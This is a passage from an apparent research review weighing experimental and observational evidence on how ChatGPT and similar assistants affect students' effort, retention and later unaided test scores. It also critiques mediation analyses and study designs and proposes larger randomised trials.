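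Right after the session, 85% of the Google group could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

If ChatGPT had simply made the exercises easier, its users should have rated them as easier. The exercises probably did feel somewhat easier with ChatGPT, since on the last two, the ChatGPT group's difficulty ratings were about 0.7 points lower than the Google group's, roughly half the gap in effort. The difference in difficulty ratings was not statistically significant, and Bergh and colleagues infer that the ChatGPT group knew the work was getting harder but had disengaged from it. Given the lower ratings on the last two exercises, that inference goes a little too far.

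The physical measures of mental effort were uninformative. Pupils normally widen under mental load, but in both groups they narrowed on the later exercises, which the students rated as harder. Perhaps the students were tiring or getting used to the laboratory. The heart-rate sensor gave usable data for only about a third of the exercises because typing disturbs a sensor on the arm.

Bergh and colleagues conclude that the lost effort appears to have been germane, the kind that builds knowledge. Their argument is reasonable, because if ChatGPT had removed only extraneous load, its users should have had more capacity for learning and remembered at least as much as the others. But the nine-point scale doesn't separate germane load from other effort. The recall questions also favour people who wrote their own code, because half of the ChatGPT group had pasted in the instructions and accepted the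 result. The experiment shows that ChatGPT users remembered less about their solutions, but it didn't test whether they had become worse at programming than the others, because nobody had to write a new program without help.

### Effort against unaided scores

A mental effort rating can have several explanations, and results on a test taken without AI help distinguish some of them. Each cell of the table compares students who had ChatGPT with students who didn't.

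| | Higher unaided score | Lower unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | ChatGPT probably removed wasted effort, and students may have used the spare capacity to learn | Students probably skipped effort that would have taught them something, or just spent less time |
| Effort not lower | ChatGPT made the same effort more productive, or kept students working | Students worked as hard on something that didn't teach them, such as managing the chatbot |

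The favourable view of the pooled results depends on studies that belong in the top left cell, and none of the studies in this section does. In one experiment in Qian and colleagues' review, AI lowered extraneous load, raised germane load and improved learning. That experiment may belong there if its test was unaided.

Stadler and colleagues' sunscreen experiment and the programming experiment both belong in the top right cell and are the best support for Yan and colleagues. However, AI users in the sunscreen experiment may have left out reasons because they had seen less content, and those in the programming experiment may have remembered less because they spent eight fewer minutes with the code.

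The students who used AI in Contractor and Reyes's study worked for as long as the others and scored higher on tests taken without AI, so they belong in the bottom left if effort is measured by time. This is some evidence against the idea that AI helps students learn only by saving effort.

The bottom right cell is the easiest to overlook, because researchers who find no drop in effort may assume nothing is wrong. One student in the programming experiment asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give hints instead of solutions. The conversation went in circles, and the student ran out of time on the second exercise. The student had made an effort, but it was largely wasted.

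Many results don't fit neatly into one cell. Fan and colleagues found no clear difference in either rated effort or knowledge. Lower effort with an equal score would be a modest success for ChatGPT, since the student could use the time she saved for another subject. A class's average can also fall in one cell while its students are spread across all four.

Deng and colleagues' pooled drop in effort places the average student in the top row without showing which column she belongs in.

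### Whether less effort causes less learning

Even a study in the top right cell shows only that effort and learning both fell. No experiment has yet shown that the drop in effort caused the drop in learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for testing what people retain after using AI to check facts, concludes that recent trials, including Liu and colleagues' experiments, do not establish engagement as the mediator, the step through which AI affects later performance.

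Stadler and colleagues tested whether germane load explained ChatGPT's effect on the recommendations. They split the effect into an indirect part that ran through germane load and a direct part that didn't. The indirect part was 0.15 and statistically significant (p = 0.020), while the direct part was 0.19 and not significant (p = 0.095), so they concluded that germane load fully explained the difference. But the direct part was larger, so taken at face value, germane load accounts for less than half of the effect. With 91 students, neither estimate is precise.

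A bigger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that nobody randomised effort. Statisticians calculate an indirect effect by multiplying two numbers. Take an invented class in which ChatGPT lowers rated effort by 1.5 points, and in which, among students with the same tool, each extra point of effort goes with 4 more marks on the test. The indirect effect is

−1.5 × 4 = −6 marks.

The first number is sound, because the researcher randomly assigned ChatGPT. The second is only a correlation. Students who like statistics try harder and also do better, partly because they already know more. Raising an average student's effort by a point might add just 1 mark. The true indirect effect would then be −1.5 marks, a quarter of the estimate, and most of any loss from ChatGPT would have another cause.

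Comparing students who spent equal time on the work wouldn't help either, because the groups would then differ in other ways, and Bergh and colleagues deliberately avoided it. Taking 24 minutes was typical for a Google user, but a ChatGPT user who took that long was probably one of those who wrote their own code.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal answer by changing how much work people handed over to AI. In this preregistered experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test alone. Most had an assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Some of these people also saw feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. For each correct answer, others earned 10 points if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1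 if they had asked for the whole solution.

The feedback roughly halved the odds of people asking for a full solution (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (odds ratio 1.51). If people had been asking for a full solution 40% of the time and getting 60% of the test right, the feedback would have changed those figures to about 24% and 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either.

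Maier and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so it caused both the drop in requests for solutions and the rise in scores. That makes it more plausible that handing over less work leads to better scores. But the feedback also prompted people to reflect on their understanding, which could have raised their scores even if they had asked for as many solutions. Asking for fewer solutions is also not quite the same as making more effort.

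### Randomising the effort

A researcher could test the causal claim by assigning effort separately from ChatGPT. Suppose she randomly divides students into four groups, who work on the same statistics problems for the same two hours:

1. The first group works without AI.
2. The second uses ChatGPT however it likes.
3. The third uses ChatGPT, but has to explain each solution in its own words before moving on.
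4. The fourth uses ChatGPT, but has to copy out each solution by hand.

Students rate their effort after every problem, and a week later everyone takes a test without AI on new problems. One group copies solutions because copying is tiring but teaches little. If copying and explaining raise effort ratings equally but only explaining brings scores up to the level of the group without AI, then students had lost a particular kind of effort, and a drop in the rating is a poor guide to harm. If both restore scores, almost any extra contact with the solutions may be enough. If neither does, even though students report trying as hard as the group without AI, the loss must come from something else, such as never having to work out how to start a problem.

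Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390 students per group, so she would need about 1,560 across four groups. That is about seventeen times as many as Stadler and colleagues had, but only a little over twice as many as Maier and colleagues recruited.

She could also have different groups use ChatGPT on none, a third, two thirds or all of the problems. Suppose average effort fell from 6 to 5 to 4 to 3 across the groups, while scores a week later were 60, 60, 54 and 45. Scores would have stayed the same with the first one-point drop in effort and fallen by nine marks with the third. This pattern couldn't prove that lower effort caused the lower scores, because students who use ChatGPT more also practise less. But it would give teachers an estimate of how much help students could have before they started to learn less.

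## Whether the gains and losses last

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking GPT-5 away, and Bastani and colleagues gave their exam in the same session as the practice. Tests this early are weak evidence of learning, even in studies without AI, because a lead or a loss may not last. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who reread the material lost their lead within days.

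A delayed test shows what students still know, and it is most informative when paired with a test on the day. Suppose students with ChatGPT score 70 on the last day of a unit and students without it score 64. If the ChatGPT group scores 50 six weeks later and the other group 56, the early lead was misleading. If those later scores are reversed, the lead lasted, although both groups forgot a lot. With only the later scores, a researcher couldn't tell whether the trailing group had forgotten more or had never learned as much. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, the ChatGPT group was 12 points behind immediately and 13 points behind after 48 hours, so the gap seems to have arisen during the session.

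Nobody seems to have counted how many trials of generative AI include a delayed test. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on AI in schools, cites a Stanford review that found only about 20 studies with a causal design among more than 800 on AI in education. Trials with a delayed test are probably even rarer.

### Trials with a delayed test

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest delayed tests, from the experiment in which young beginners learned Python with or without Codex. The researchers paired learners with similar pre-test scores and randomly gave Codex to one of each pair. Of the 90 who started, 69 finished. In each of the 45 exercises, learners wrote a short program, with or without Codex, and then all of them modified a working program by hand. They were tested without help a day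 after the training and again a week later with new tasks.

| Task | With Codex in training | Without AI | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs in training | 80% | 44% | 1.67 |
| Writing programs, a day later | 61% | 63% | −0.05 |
| Modifying programs, a day later | 60% | 59% | 0.01 |
| Writing programs, a week later | 59% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Modifying programs, a week later | 48% | 35% | 0.41 |

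The learners who had trained without AI lost more over the week, the opposite of what Yan and colleagues' argument predicts. But neither gap at one week was statistically significant. With groups of 33 and 36, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.41 runs from about −0.07 to 0.89.

The advantage a week later came entirely from learners who had done well on the pre-test, which covered a simpler programming language. Among them, the Codex group scored 86% on writing programs, compared with 63% for the others. Among learners with low pre-test scores, the figures were 34% and 36%. Each of the four groups had only 16 to 18 people, so this is weak evidence that needs testing in a larger trial. The Codex learners also completed 91% of the exercises, compared with 79% for the others, and they modified programs without help throughout. They may have remembered more because they covered more material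 and still practised on their own.

The Middlebury experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* had much less attrition, with 205 of 211 students returning about a week later. By then, the AI group's lead on the knowledge test had shrunk from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.21. The later lead was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), and the shrinkage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.321). Cheating probably doesn't explain the later lead, because supervisors saw no one break the rules in the second session and no student admitted to it. The students hadn't known that there would be a second test, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

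Other early leads faded further. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who used ChatGPT or Google did better at first than people with an electronic textbook, but three weeks later they scored about the same on tests of knowledge and understanding. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared a chatbot with books and web searches. The chatbot group was ahead of the book group straight after studying, but its average lead had narrowed two weeks later. In both studies, the chatbot users ended up about level with the others.

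### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui found a clear loss after a longer delay. He gave 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and he told the rest to use no chatbots. About 45 days later he invited everyone back without saying why, so nobody could study beforehand, and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.24 to 1.12).

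Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. Among them, the ChatGPT group scored 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale. Attrition of 29% can distort a result, but the missing students in the two groups would have had to differ greatly to produce this one. For the gap to vanish, the missing ChatGPT students would have had to score about 2.7 points higher than the missing students from the other group.

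A bigger problem is that Barcaui did not test students at the end of the two weeks. He concludes that students with ChatGPT forgot faster, but his forgetting curves are based on the assumption that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with, since they reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others.

After adjusting for study time, Barcaui found a smaller gap of 0.65 points. That estimate is hard to rely on because the students reported their own hours and the published figures are inconsistent. The means and standard deviations for study time imply a t statistic of about 10.9, but the article gives 4.92.

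It is also unclear how much of the test covered what each student had studied. Barcaui writes that all the students studied the same topics, but also that he assigned each of them one topic at random. The test covered all the topics. If each student prepared only one, most of the questions were about material they had heard only in classmates' talks or not at all, and the test partly measured general knowledge of AI. He also didn't check whether the comparison group followed the rule against using chatbots. Most of these students used ChatGPT often, so some may have broken the rule, in which case the true gap could be larger than the one he found.

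### Seven weeks of practice with AI

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students in an American statistics course for seven weeks. The study had no group without AI. All the students first attempted questions on multiple regression with an AI agent that withheld the solutions, and then had the same lesson. Akgun and Toker then randomly assigned them to practise with questions that the agent adapted to their earlier answers, with a fixed list of questions from the agent, or by asking the agent whatever they liked.

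At the end of the semester, the 89 students in the analysis averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100 respectively. The students with adapted questions scored 0.92 standard deviations higher than those who directed their own study. The trial suggests that some ways of practising with AI are better than others, but it can't show whether students who practise with AI remember more or less than students who don't.

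Even the comparison between kinds of practice is uncertain. Akgun and Toker excluded students who hadn't followed the procedures, which may have removed less diligent students from the two more demanding groups. Those groups were smaller, with 27 and 28 students against 34. Although the test after the first lesson and the final test were parallel 14-question versions, scores on the first didn't predict scores on the second at all, which suggests that the test measured individual students' knowledge poorly. Because students kept revising regularly during the seven weeks, their final scores don't show what they would have retained without revision.

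### Mathematics problems before and after ChatGPT

Trials that last a few weeks can't show the effects of years of ordinary AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks for those effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show who used AI, so the study compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer in seconds, with problems that require reading a graph and adjusting it on the screen, which are much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

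After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students sped up on word problems but not on graph problems, as expected if they had begun relying on AI. Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The relative drop was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, and there was no detectable change in fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. Changes that affected both kinds of problem equally, such as weaker students or a redesigned platform, cancel out in this comparison.

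The team then examined a test that ALEKS runs for colleges to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others alone at home. The table shows the change for word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release.

| | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No detectable change | 11.6% lower |
| Odds of a correct answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

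The 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is the figure that matters for learning, and it comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, a fall of that size would reduce their score to about 53%. The 95% interval for the fall is wide, from 2% to 44%. The team also assumed that the effect grew at a constant rate, because they estimated a decline of about 2.6% per quarter and compounded it over eleven quarters.

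Rismanchian and colleagues treat the opposite results on supervised and unsupervised tests as strong evidence against other explanations. The reversal shows that students probably used AI on the unsupervised test, but it is weaker evidence that earlier AI use caused the fall on the supervised one. If students' reading had worsened for some unrelated reason, they would have done worse on word problems under supervision, while students at home could have made up the difference with a chatbot, producing the same results. Such a decline would have had to start around the time of ChatGPT's release, because the two kinds of problem had followed similar trends before then. But the data on correct answers begin only in mid-2020, which leaves just over two years before the release in which an earlier change could be detected.

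The study times and the test scores also come from different groups of students, so nobody can tell whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got word problems wrong. Four of the five researchers disclose that they work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, came closer to measuring individual students' AI use. They obtained 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then.

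Because students started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each new user's change in scores with the change among students who never used it, a method called difference-in-differences. Average time per homework assignment, for example, fell from 64 minutes to about 45 among users and stayed at 64 among the others, so the estimated effect is a drop of 19 minutes. The comparison gives the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Before students started using AI, the two groups' scores were almost identical and moved together.

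Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than those of non-users, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The loss on entrance exams for high school and university took longer to appear. In June 2025, users scored about 7% lower on these exams on average, but those who had started at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high-school exam and 18% lower on the university exam. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI. Strömberg and colleagues infer that short studies underestimate the long-run harm from AI.

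Monthly exam scores fell by an estimated 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. The figure is large partly because a student's average over seven to nine subjects varies less than a score in one subject, which makes any loss look bigger in standard deviations. But the loss in mathematics alone is still 0.84 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. However, the Turkish loss was only 0.19 standard deviations, so the two results are similar only as percentages.

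A loss this big is also hard to explain by homework alone. Students who used AI saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, about 5 or 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these students probably handed over other schoolwork to AI too, and that missing practice at home may have made lessons harder to follow.

### What else could explain the Chinese results

A change in a student's life may lead them both to start using AI and to do worse at school. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Strömberg and colleagues answer that a fall of more than 20% over six months is extremely rare without AI, and happened to only five students who weren't using it. Family upheavals are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole effect, although they could explain a small part, as Demombynes also thinks. A gradual loss of interest in school is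 harder to rule out as a partial cause, because it could lead a student to stop doing homework properly and start using a chatbot for it.

Another weakness is that students reported their starting dates from memory. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each app, but nobody verified that they did. If the reported dates were too late, scores would have begun to fall before them, but Strömberg and colleagues found no such fall. Dates that were too early would make the loss look more gradual without changing its eventual size.

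Teachers might also have changed their exams as more students used AI. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the loss was about 23% on county-wide exams, which had the same questions for every school.

The evidence on entrance exams is weaker than the evidence on monthly exams because students take each entrance exam only once, so there is no earlier trend to compare. The largest losses also come from students who had started using AI by June 2023, when few students in the county used it. These early users had to find the tools before Chinese apps made them easy to use, and they may have been unusual in ways the records don't capture.

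Students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5% on monthly exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. AI may have caused this difference, but students who were struggling or losing interest may also have used it more.

The results of the Chinese study and the Middlebury experiment are compatible, although *The 50 Percent Problem* treats the first as clear evidence of harm and dismisses the second as too unlike ordinary use. The Middlebury students with AI spent as long learning, on average, as those without it, while most AI users in the Chinese study rushed their homework. The Chinese users who didn't rush scored about as well as non-users, but students chose how long to work, so this doesn't prove that longer homework would restore the others' scores.

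Neither large observational study shows whether the losses last after students stop using AI. The Chinese students were presumably still using it when they took the exams. The estimated loss five months after students started using AI shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted.

### Novelty and the length of a course

A novelty effect is a gain that comes from a tool being new, for example because students pay more attention in the first lessons with it. If novelty explained ChatGPT's gains, the gains should be smaller in longer courses, but the meta-analyses differ on whether they are.

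This comparison would be a poor test of novelty even if the results agreed. A longer course gives novelty more time to wear off, which would shrink students' advantage, but it also gives them more practice with the chatbot and more of any accompanying teaching, which would increase it. The courses also differ in subject and in the type of final test. To isolate novelty, researchers would need to measure the same students' advantage repeatedly during one course, using tests of similar difficulty taken without the chatbot.

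The length of a course also doesn't show whether learning lasts. A test ten weeks after a two-week course measures what students remember after they stop studying, but a test on the last day of a twelve-week course does not.

Novelty can't fully explain the learning gains from AI, since most students now use it. More than 80% of students at Middlebury already used AI when Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment, and the AI group still learned more. In China, the loss on monthly exams was small in the first month and grew for about six months, while students spent less and less time on homework. Strömberg and colleagues think students needed time to learn how to hand their homework over to AI. A short experiment could therefore find gains that come from excitement about a new tool and miss losses that appear once students know how to use it to avoid work.

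### A trial that could settle durability

Most of Trattner's protocol for studying AI-assisted fact-checking would also work in a classroom. Some people practise with AI, some do the same practice without it, and some spend the same amount of time on something unrelated. Everyone then takes a delayed test on new problems without AI. The third group is useful because students who practised with AI may do worse on the test than those who practised alone but still have learned more than those who didn't practise at all.

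Adding a test on the last day gives students practice that helps them remember the material. Those who had let ChatGPT do their recalling for them might benefit most, so the test could shrink the loss that the researchers want to measure. Trattner's protocol therefore treats any earlier test as part of the treatment. One solution is to test each student only once, randomly assigned to either the last day or six weeks later.

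This takes a lot of students. To detect a change in the gap between two groups, with different students tested at each time, the number needed in each of the four groups is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / change²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. If a lead of 0.2 standard deviations on the last day disappears completely within six weeks, a trial needs about 780 students per group to detect it. If the lead only halves, it needs about 3,100. None of the existing trials with delayed tests comes close, so a small shift in the gap between one test and the next means very little.

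Such a trial could be feasible, with less attrition, in schools that already keep exam records, because students would take the delayed tests anyway. Researchers could randomly assign whole classes to do their homework in supervised sessions for a term, some with a chatbot and some without. Supervising both groups would keep the control group from secretly using AI and make it easy to record any difference in homework time. Assigning whole classes would require more students than the formula gives.

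After that term, all the classes would return to the same homework rules, and researchers would follow their exam results for another year. The results would show whether the classes that had used the chatbot were still behind at the end of that year or had caught up.

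## Whether the kind of help decides what is learned

One student might have a chatbot solve every homework problem, while a classmate writes her own solutions and asks it where they go wrong. Many researchers therefore think that whether ChatGPT helps students learn depends on how they use it. On this view, an average effect near zero could come from averaging a use that teaches a lot with one that prevents learning, and teachers should ask which kind of help to allow.

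If the kind of help decides what is learned, that would explain why the trials disagree so much. But this is hard to establish, because in most studies students chose their own kind of help, and those who chose well might have learned more with any kind.

### What each kind of help leaves to the student

A student in a probability course might have to find the chance of getting at least one six in four rolls of a die. The quickest method is to calculate the chance of rolling no six, which is (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48, and subtract it from 1 to get about 0.52. ChatGPT could help the student in at least four ways.

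| Kind of help | What ChatGPT provides | What the student still does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.52, perhaps with the full calculation | Reads it, and perhaps checks it |
| Hint | A suggestion to start with the chance of no six | Works out why that helps, then calculates |
| Explanation | Why the chances of independent events multiply, with a different example | Sees how the idea applies here, then calculates |
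| Feedback | A comment on her own attempt, 4 × 1/6 = 0.67, that the same method would give more than 1 for seven rolls | Makes the attempt, finds the mistake and tries again |

The hardest step is probably thinking to use the chance of no six. The hint gives the student that step, while the explanation and the feedback leave it to her. So a hint doesn't always leave more of the thinking to the student than an explanation does.

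The kinds of help also overlap. A student who keeps asking for hints eventually gets the whole answer, and Maier and colleagues cite research on older tutoring systems in which students who did this tended to learn less. But a beginner who has no idea where to start may learn more from studying a complete solution than from a hint she can't use.

### Asking for solutions or explanations

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) compared requests for solutions with requests for explanations. It reports two laboratory experiments at a German university in June 2024 with 176 students, nearly all new to Python or beginners. The students had 45 minutes to work through 24 short topics, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. About half also had a chat window with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. All the students took a 20-question test without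 AI before and after the session.

The laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting in the first experiment. Lehmann and colleagues ran the experiment again three weeks later with pasting enabled.

| | Pasting blocked (107 students) | Pasting enabled (69 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to ChatGPT per user | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Share of messages asking for solutions | 42% | 64% |
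| Share of messages asking for explanations | 31% | 18% |
| Exercises solved, with ChatGPT / without | 16.3 / 15.1 | 18.0 / 14.3 |
| Improvement on the test, with ChatGPT / without | 5.4 / 4.8 | 5.0 / 4.2 |

Neither difference in improvement was statistically significant. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports effects of 0.25 and 0.42 for these experiments, but those figures match the gaps in final scores alone, and roughly half of each gap existed before the students had any help.

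The accident changed what students asked for. ChatGPT users who could paste asked for about three more solutions each than those who couldn't, but no more explanations, and 42% of their requests for solutions came before they had tried the exercise. They solved 1.7 more exercises, but got 1.4 fewer test questions right than users without pasting who had solved the same number of exercises. This loss roughly offset the benefit of solving more exercises.

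Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but reduces their understanding of each one. However, exercises that ChatGPT solved count as solved by the student, so a student who did ten herself and pasted in solutions to five more is compared with one who did all fifteen. A simpler interpretation is that she may understand her ten topics well and have learned almost nothing from the other five.

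The evidence on explanations is more modest. Among students who had solved the same number of exercises, each request for an explanation was associated with about 0.25 more correct answers on the final test. Overall, requests for explanations were not associated with higher scores. Because students chose whether to ask, even the first result is only a correlation.

ChatGPT helped students who had scored above the median on the first test more than it helped the rest, by about 2.5 questions out of 20. Researchers usually find the opposite at work, where AI helps the weakest most. A student who knows a little Python probably has a better idea of what to ask.

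The team also studied 113 students in two graduate programming courses in the Netherlands in spring 2023. They couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's homework code resembled code that ChatGPT wrote for the same question. Code identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.02 lower on each later question. To better estimate the causal effect, they used ChatGPT's outages, which stopped some students from using it while they worked. This estimate put the loss on each later question at 0.06.

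That estimate is hard to take literally. It implies that a student who had submitted ten such answers would score 0.6 lower on the next question than if her code had nothing in common with ChatGPT's, yet the average grade was 0.95. These were also homework grades, and students could use ChatGPT on the later questions too. The direction of the result is plausible, but we can learn little from its size about what students could do alone.

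### Six ways to use a coding assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested more experienced people. Their 52 participants were programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write both programs correctly on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

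In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the comparison group, who were not given an AI assistant, used AI anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and were not significantly faster at programming. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Those without AI had run into more errors while programming and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find them.

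The researchers then watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
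| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

This looks like strong evidence that the kind of help decides what people learn. The 12 people in the top three groups averaged 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. The best group had the assistant write its code, so the questions it asked afterwards may have been what mattered. The people who spent longest on the task scored lowest, perhaps because they had the assistant fix errors, the part of the task that taught the most.

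But nobody assigned these uses, so *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper on AI and practice, treats the average effect of AI in this experiment as causal and the contrast between patterns of use as only descriptive. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The scores in the table imply an average of about 51% with AI, and so about 66% without it, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.

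Suppose AI lowered everyone's score by 15 points however they used it, and the patterns of use only separated people who would have done better anyway from those who would have done worse. In a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom half 0.8 below. The top half of the AI users would then average 68% and the bottom half 34%, almost exactly what Shen and Tamkin found.

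Sorting that perfect is very unlikely, so how people used the assistant probably did matter, but the quiz scores alone can't show how much. We also can't safely conclude that asking good questions protected people from the loss. The top 12 scored about as well as the average person without AI, but if they were the most diligent people in their group, they should have scored above that average.

### Who chooses which kind of help

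Some evidence suggests that stronger students choose better uses. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), 572 students learned some Esperanto. Those who pasted more of the practice questions into ChatGPT attempted more questions but did worse on the exam. Women with high grades pasted the least and scored best. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who felt confident about the task or enjoyed effortful thinking asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test. How often people asked for answers varied far more from person to person than from one problem to the next for the same person.

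The Middlebury experiment suggests that selection doesn't always work this way. Students who had ChatGPT write for them had scored higher on the first test than those who used it to explain things. A week later, the students who used it for explanations were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the students without AI, and those who had it write for them were 0.24 behind. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain the reversal, though a lack of interest might. Students who used ChatGPT for both purposes had the largest lead straight after studying, at 0.58, and were still 0.28 ahead a week later. The groups were so small that none of these later differences is reliable.

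### Assigning the kind of help

A researcher can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same AI and randomly choosing who gets a particular kind of help from it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did something like this. One was Bastani and colleagues' comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor. In another, described in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, econometrics students at a selective Chilean university had an assistant built for their course, and some also got guidance on using it. Hou and colleagues, in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), gave some undergraduates who were new to construction engineering a five-step sequence of prompts for clarifying, organising and connecting the material.

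The table shows how much better or worse students with the extra element did on a later test than students who had the same or a similar AI without it.

| Extra element | Subject | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers, from an AI that had the solutions | Mathematics, Turkey | 0.18 |
| Five-step sequence of prompts | Construction engineering | 0.78 |
| Guidance on using the assistant | Econometrics, Chile | 0.22 |
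| Having to take notes | Reading, secondary schools | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| A tutor designed to guide students through the task | Java programming, Germany | −0.06 |
| Written advice on using AI to learn | Esperanto, Britain | −0.16 |

Four of the six differences favour steering students towards doing more of the thinking. This supports the view that the kind of help matters, and it is better evidence than any comparison of people who chose how to use AI. But outside the construction engineering experiment, which had only 95 students in three groups, the gains are about 0.2 or less, much smaller than the gaps between patterns of use in Shen and Tamkin's table.

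The Esperanto experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Franco and colleagues' advice led students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't rise. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval around −0.16 runs from roughly −0.36 to 0.04, so the advice is unlikely to have helped much on average. Women with high grades appeared to gain the most from guided access, while the effects for men and students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Perhaps students pasted in questions because they were struggling, and doing it less didn't help them learn.

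Even a randomised comparison shows only the combined effect of all parts of an intervention. Trattner points out that an interface feature differs from what a person does with it. A student can ignore a hint, or make a required click without thinking. A different problem with the five-step sequence is that a student could follow most of the steps with lecture slides and no AI. Hou and colleagues had no group that did this, so the gain may come from the study method rather than the AI.

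Aysa Fan (2026) proposes a more direct test in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Researchers would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, and link records of AI use to independent tests.

### Leaving the choice open

Maier and colleagues tried to change what people asked for without restricting the assistant, which ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. By default it only explained how to approach a problem, but it gave the complete answer if someone explicitly asked.

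The feedback that some people saw after each problem roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. About 38% still asked at least once, much the same as with the plain assistant. The feedback mainly seems to have stopped a habit from forming. After asking for one answer, people without the feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw it.

| Practice condition | Test score without AI |
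|---|---|
| No AI | 65% |
| Assistant only | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 67% |
| Assistant with points for using less help | 58% |
| Assistant with feedback and points | 64% |

People who got the feedback scored about the same as people who had practised without AI, so the experiment suggests that the feedback can prevent a loss, not that it improves learning. Even the prevention is uncertain, because Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, as they had planned, and the usual 95% interval for the effect on test scores (an odds ratio from 0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The assistant alone also did no detectable harm, perhaps because people had to ask for the answer. Making answers slightly harder to get may achieve much of what a specially designed tutor does, as blocking pasting did in Germany.

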